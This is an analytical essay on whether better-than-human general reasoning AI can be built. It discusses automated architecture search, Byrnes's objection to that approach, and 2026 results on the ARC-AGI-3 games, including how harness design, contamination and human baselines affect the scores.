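Clune wants to automate the search for an architecture, but he also makes a good case that the search could fail. He rejects the approach of defining intelligence and rewarding whatever scores highest, even with a perfect test. One problem is that the scores may not distinguish between candidates. Bacteria, for example, would all score zero on an IQ test, so you couldn't tell which ones to breed. The other problem is deception, in which the changes that raise the score lead only to a mediocre design.

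Inventions often have unpredictable histories. The microwave oven came out of research on radar, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced it. Similarly, the earlier designs that lead to a good reasoning system may not be especially good at reasoning. Searching for such a system by rewarding better reasoning would then be like searching for thirty choices that all have to be right together.

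The record so far is more encouraging, at least for modest goals. AutoML-Zero's programs improved through small discoveries, each of which made the next possible. ASI-ARCH found designs that beat the existing methods at an almost constant rate throughout its 1,773 trials. But that rate counts designs that beat a fixed baseline, so it shows that many slightly better versions of DeltaNet exist but not how far the improvements could go. The finalists are also similar, since they all add several parallel paths for information and a learned mechanism that sets how much each path contributes.

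A search is less likely to reach a dead end if it keeps designs that are different as well as designs that score well. Clune proposes letting the problems change along with the learners. POET, an algorithm he worked on, creates new environments while it trains systems to deal with them, so that skills learned in one may be useful in another. He admits that nobody knows what objective to give the program that creates the environments.

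### Byrnes's objection

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm of a general AI themselves. He accepts that automated searches will help adjust it, for instance by choosing the number of layers, but he doubts that a search will produce the main design and leave people with an algorithm they can't explain.

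His first reason is that automated design suits programs that are very complicated but take little computation to run. A program that recognises trucks, for example, has to capture a lot of detail about shapes and colours but runs in a fraction of a second. Automated design suits learning algorithms less well, because they can take weeks to run on a large computer and rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to occur again.

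The second reason is the length of a trial. Byrnes thinks one trial could take months or more than a year if a new system has to build up its understanding of the world from nothing. A search might then get only dozens of results. Fifty results that each show only whether a design is better or worse can distinguish at most 2⁵⁰ designs, or about 10¹⁵, far fewer than Zoph and Le's search could choose from. With so few results, programmers would study each one and think about what to change.

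Byrnes also expects a design found by blind search to run slowly. If a network made of matrix multiplications has to sort a list, training may produce a clumsy way to do it by multiplying matrices. A programmer who knew the system had to sort would use an ordinary sorting routine, which could be faster by orders of magnitude.

Byrnes wrote that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers would have heard of. But in 2025 a DeepMind team reported in *Nature* that an automated search had found a reinforcement-learning rule that outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games, although people had designed the framework that the search filled in. The argument about speed applies to searches that store the algorithm in a network's weights. It applies less to a language model that writes readable code and can call the same sorting routine as a programmer.

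The argument about long trials still holds, but Byrnes's view is compatible with the reachability claim. If learning algorithms are simple enough for people to invent, a better one may be easier to reach than the search experiments suggest. He and Clune disagree about whether people or an automated search will find it.

### What changes when AI systems do the research

Automated search is harder to distinguish from hand design when the search system reads papers, forms hypotheses and interprets its results. ASI-ARCH does something like Byrnes's "usual engineering approach", with language models in place of the engineers. If such systems become good researchers, the number of trials matters less, because they can choose each one better.

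So far, language models seem to be better at suggesting ideas than at judging them. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers found research proposals by language models more novel than those of human experts, but less varied and less feasible. They also cite evidence that language models don't reliably evaluate their own ideas. Their system therefore uses a statistical model to judge proposals, which learns from the results so far, predicts how well each new proposal will do, and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

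A simple rule for using such predictions is to add each proposal's predicted gain to its uncertainty and try the highest total first. A proposal with a predicted gain of 3 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 4, while one with a predicted gain of 2 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 6. The search tries the second proposal first because it might be much better than expected, and the result will be informative either way.

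Yu and colleagues tested the combination on AutoResearch, a task in which a system improves a program for training a small neural network. It reduced the network's error measure about 2.4 times as much as the language model did when it only reflected on its own results. The procedure that people designed around the language model also mattered in a test by Xu and colleagues. They gave one language model 120 attempts in ASI-ARCH and 120 in OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving programs. In ASI-ARCH, 37.4 per cent of the attempts produced a usable design, compared with 8.3 per cent in OpenEvolve.

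However, a language model could replace some of the human contribution. When GPT-5.5, a newer model, compiled the digest of research papers, a run of 120 results scored slightly better than a run that used the human digest. There was only one run of each kind, so this suggests that the two digests were about equally useful.

Using AI systems as researchers also doesn't make the experiments shorter. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with four spent on thinking and programming and six on training. If an AI system did the thinking and programming instantly, each cycle would still take six days, and progress would be only 1.7 times as fast. Larger gains would have to come from needing fewer cycles, running more of them at once, or using smaller experiments that predict the results of large ones.

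A better architecture could in turn make a better AI researcher. Suppose each improvement makes the research 10 per cent faster. If each also takes 5 per cent more work than the last, the wait between improvements shrinks by about 5 per cent each time, and progress accelerates. If each takes 20 per cent more work, the wait grows by about 9 per cent each time. ASI-ARCH doesn't show which case is more realistic, because its discoveries were never used to improve the system itself. In the main search, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did the designing, and the largest models built to the new designs had 1.3 billion weights.

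## How general-purpose models perform on unfamiliar tasks

Experimenters can now test the existence claim more directly than by arguing from games, theorems or evolution. Language models attempt almost any task that people can put into words or pictures, so experimenters can give them new problems and compare their results with people's.

### How general models arose

The leading general models came about in three stages:

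1. **Design.** People invented the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.
2. **Pre-training.** The network learns to predict the next token of an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote.
3. **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a sum or a program, and an automatic check marks each one. In a common version, if two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, and training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely. Zoph and Le trained their controller by much the same rule.

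*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the last two stages developed. From 2019 to 2024, models improved mainly through more data and computation, without further changes in architecture. In 2022, researchers found that models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1 and o3 systems then showed how much a model could gain from extra computation on each question. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model of the same name, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend).

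General-purpose models were built with neither self-play from scratch nor automated architecture search, so much of the argument from board games does not apply to them. Premise 1 is irrelevant because nobody built these models out of superhuman specialists. Premise 2 fits them badly because, although their design contains little about any particular task, their training data contains a large share of what people have written down. In this respect they are more like the first AlphaGo, which learned from human experts before practising against itself, than like AlphaGo Zero.

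General-purpose models support a weaker form of the first half of premise 3, that a general method can learn to reason about many subjects if it starts with a vast amount of human text. They also matter for premise 5. People designed the architecture of these models by hand, so the difficulty of automated search was not an obstacle to reaching whatever level of reasoning the models have.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a system trained to imitate people could surpass them. Its example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the law behind it. Brahe's journal records facts that he couldn't predict, so an AI that had to predict the next number in it would do better if it worked out how planets move.

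This shows that predicting human text doesn't limit a system to human-level performance, though training may not find the law, since a network might get most of the accuracy from a crude rule of thumb. The same essay mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further, because the automatic check rewards a correct answer whether or not any person would have found it.

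### What the ARC tests ask

The best-known tests of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks come from Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of small puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow, and the new grid might contain outlines of other shapes. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format, but its rules interact or apply in several steps. The score on both is the share of puzzles solved.

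ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

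| Test | Task | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | about 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with several interacting rules | about 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out a game's rules and aim by playing | a few minutes to 20 minutes |

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, it earns

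(h/a)²

of the credit for that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25 per cent, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions in the game count. At launch the credit for a level stopped at 100 per cent, so playing faster than the baseline earned no bonus.

Later levels also carry more weight. For example, if a game's six levels were weighted 1 to 6, a player who completed the first three at the human baseline and then got stuck would score 6/21, or 29 per cent.

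### How people do on them

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, explained in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but that among any five to ten people's combined answers there was a correct one for every puzzle.

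OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the benchmark. Someone who finished every level with 44 per cent more actions than the baseline would get the same score. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because the formula penalises extra actions heavily.

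The choice of human baseline also matters. At launch, ARC-AGI-3's baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize now uses the median among players who completed the level. If six of ten players complete a level, the median falls between the third and fourth best of the ten. That median is better than a typical member of the public but well short of the best person, the standard for narrow superhuman performance.

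### From half a per cent to most of the games

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished "semi-private" games. Another 25 games are public, and it reserves 55 more for competitions (*Schema*, 2026). The table gives scores on the semi-private games unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | March | about 0.5% | |
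| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | reported in December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | reported in December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | reported in December | 81.2% | |

The Decoder reported in March that the best score at release was 0.37 per cent. The later figure of about 0.5 per cent probably reflects the more lenient baseline.

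The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report on results the foundation released on 4 December. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the date and the competition results but doesn't mention the commercial models, so the last three rows are less certain than the others.

Scores on the older tests also rose. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed 37.6 per cent as the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, well above the average person's score of 66 per cent.

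### Why the same model scores 63 or 100 per cent

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. In a game, it turns each screen into text, passes the model's choice to the game, and controls which parts of its history the model sees. A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so it can use what it has learned about the game only if the harness shows it the relevant text again.

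OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 past screens. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

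The two figures for Astra have the same explanation. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "provider adapter" kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

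| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of thinking hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The model probably still reasons at "none", since it can work things out in the text it writes. But the table suggests that Astra lost most of its points in the standard harness because it forgot things, rather than because it couldn't understand the games.

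The standard harness's figure is better for comparing companies' models, because they all get the same interface. The adapter's figure seems fairer for comparing a model with people. People remember why they made each move, and a test that wiped their memory after every move would be a poor measure of their reasoning. The adapter may still favour the model slightly, since the model can consult an exact record of earlier moves and ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad.

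A harness can also contain the solution. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which the harness had been built by hand, and 0 per cent on a game that was new to the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

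*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that falls between these cases. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. They report a score of 98.98 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing any weights. ARC Prize hasn't verified this, and a rule of rerunning low-scoring games with a stronger model and keeping the better score raised the figure. Still, the result suggests that models which scored a few per cent in the standard harness could already represent the rules of most of these games but lacked a good procedure for finding them.

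### Whether the games are still unfamiliar

A test stops measuring reasoning on unfamiliar tasks if developers train their models on tasks like those in the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this can happen even when the test puzzles stay secret. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, uses a program to check the answers, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, the secret ones may differ little from those the model has trained on.

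The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of integers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in ARC's colour code. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC material in training, though the test doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

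Competition results are better evidence of how much practice can raise a score. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model had scored about the same a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles. A network of that size knows very little about anything else, so a specialist can get a moderate ARC score. The same problem arises with the program that solves every Raven's matrix and nothing else.

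ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for. Its designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They compared the games with one another using a rule about program length. For example, if two games each need a 1,000-line program to solve, but one program of 1,000 lines or fewer could solve both, they are too similar. The rule can't compare the games with practice games that a company has made for itself.

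Opus 5 is the best-documented case in which a higher score may not reflect better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the model's jump in score to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5, unlike its earlier models, after the test's format had become public, and it hasn't explained the gain. Guanghan Ning found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games that Ning maintains. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less usual way.

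As Ning says, this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre. But one game is weak evidence, and Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on. The strictest conclusion would be that a new ARC game is not out of distribution for a well-prepared model. That seems too strict for games whose rules the model has to discover. It would also apply to most people who took the test, since many of them have played puzzle games.

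A test is therefore most informative when its format first appears. By that standard, the best models of March 2026 did badly, scoring below 1 per cent. But they took the test under conditions that made them forget, and Zeng and colleagues got high scores with Opus 4.8, which also predates the public format, according to The Decoder. The people who designed Zeng and colleagues' harness knew the format, however, so they may have done some of the reasoning about unfamiliar games themselves.

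### How much experience a new task takes

In mid-2025, Kamradt told Scientific American that the algorithm in a person's head was orders of magnitude more efficient than anything in AI. ARC Prize expected that even once models could finish the games, they would still take more actions than people because they would need to explore far more.

That prediction failed. ARC Prize ran Astra at maximum effort with the adapter and compared it with about 500 members of the public who had not been selected for skill at puzzles. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize describes the pattern in recent models as almost binary, because a model that has understood how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

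The records of Astra's games give an idea of how it did this. It made up a shorthand for each game and used it to note the objects, their coordinates, the rules it had worked out so far and the next steps of its plan. In a separate test where it could write programs, it built tools as it played. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added one for combat and one that predicted where patrols would move.

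AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to pass the best humans, and because it started from nothing, that figure includes all the experience it ever had. Astra needs only a few minutes' worth of moves to learn a small game, but this leaves out everything it learned beforehand, including more text than anyone could read and possibly a great many practice puzzles. The two figures are therefore not fully comparable. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes earlier experience into account, but the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't.

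People also bring experience to the test, and nobody knows how to measure that experience and a system's training on one scale. The result does show that a trained system can learn a new game of this sort from less interaction than most people need. This matters in practice because trying things out is often the expensive part of a task.

People still cost less than AI systems on these games. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. The claim that better-than-human general reasoning systems can be built doesn't depend on cost, and the price of running models tends to fall, so the difference mainly affects how useful such systems are now.

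### Whether practice in mathematics and code carries over

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, mostly in mathematics and code. If it improved reasoning only on those tasks, general models would be a collection of narrow skills with a shared interface. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper comes close to this view. It argues that reasoning models can automate any domain where they have enough background knowledge and answers can be checked exactly, but that elsewhere they remain tied to what their training covered. It describes human reasoning, by contrast, as "not bound by domain knowledge".

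Human reasoning also depends on familiar content, as people's trouble with finding the longest route shows, so the contrast with models is overdrawn. The claim about models is harder to assess because a clean test needs a control. Experimenters would take one pre-trained model, give one copy reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, give another copy the same amount of some other training, and compare the two on tasks that neither training set contained. Successive commercial models don't provide this comparison because developers change the data, size and training all at once and publish few details.

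Such evidence is easy to misread, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show. OpenAI credits the model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8 per cent on puzzle games that ordinary people can play. That score overstated how poorly its mathematical skill carried over, because the model did much better when it could retain its own reasoning. Even then, it scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, below the estimated human average of 48 per cent, so its ability in mathematics had not made it a good player.

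Robotics, however, provides some evidence that general-purpose models can improve at unfamiliar tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. Anthropic also says the model improved on robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on.

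Moving a robot's arms has little in common with writing proofs, so this would be transfer between very different tasks. However, the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out related training. The claim also comes from the company that sells the model. The rise from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent between two versions doesn't show which change in training produced it.

### General ability and narrow skill come apart

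General and narrow ability can each exist without the other. Game programs show that narrow ability can exist without general ability, and *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) adds an example beyond board games. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players see only part of the map. At first, it could play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it had trained on, whereas even weak human players have no trouble with a new map.

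GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. These are successes at unfamiliar tasks, but many people have done equally well, and nobody claims that the model is the best player in the world. In robotics, Fable 5.2 outperformed most, but not all, of the systems that engineers had built specifically to control robots.

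Predicting text and solving checkable problems reward a model for being fairly good at many things, whereas AlphaZero trained for one game at a time. A general model could therefore likewise reason well about unfamiliar problems and still lose every chess game to Stockfish. If the rules allow it to write and run programs, as in Astra's maze test, it could play far better by writing a chess program or running an existing one than by choosing the moves itself.

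So a general model that plays chess badly is little evidence against premise 4, just as AlphaZero's strength is little evidence for it. A model's weakness at a bounded task is stronger evidence if people can learn the task quickly and the model can't, because the weakness then reflects the model's ability to learn as well as how much it has practiced.

### Whether a system already reasons better than people

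Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is one possible piece of evidence that better-than-human general reasoning systems already exist. It played games whose rules it had never seen, without instructions, and solved nearly all of them in fewer moves than most people who finished them. The games belong to the ARC tests, which Chollet designed to distinguish stored knowledge from reasoning on the spot. Each version of the tests looked out of reach for AI when it appeared. ARC Prize concludes that Astra surpassed human parity in action efficiency and calls the result a step change. Outside puzzle games, thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic claims Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Such problems are unfamiliar at least in the sense that no solution was available to learn from.

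When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, they fit on a small grid, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Doctors, managers and scientists face problems with none of these features, and part of their work is deciding what the problem is.

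The human baseline is also too weak for premise 4, which requires a system to beat the best all-round person. ARC Prize compared Astra with the median result among members of the public who finished each level. Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average, a large enough margin that it would probably beat a stricter baseline on many levels too, but we can't tell from an average how many. No one has published a test in which very able people had pencil and paper, time to practise on the public games and a reason to care about the score. That would be a fairer comparison for a model whose developers may have prepared it for the format.

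The solved physics problems have a different weakness as evidence. If a company tries its model on many open problems and announces only the ones it solved, readers can't work out the success rate. A solution is also little evidence of breadth, because deep expertise in one field could produce it. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that it is very capable in some areas and weak in others. Premise 4 allows for that, but someone would have to test the model on enough varied tasks to establish whether its strengths outweigh its weaknesses overall.

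The evidence therefore supports, with some confidence, a narrower claim that by late 2026 at least one system learned short, self-contained puzzle games better than most people do when it could refer back to its own reasoning. It is unclear whether this extends to kinds of tasks that no developer has prepared for, and the results on Witness are a reason to doubt it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones. The first scores on it should be better evidence than any later ones, because they will come from models that developers trained before they could see the format.
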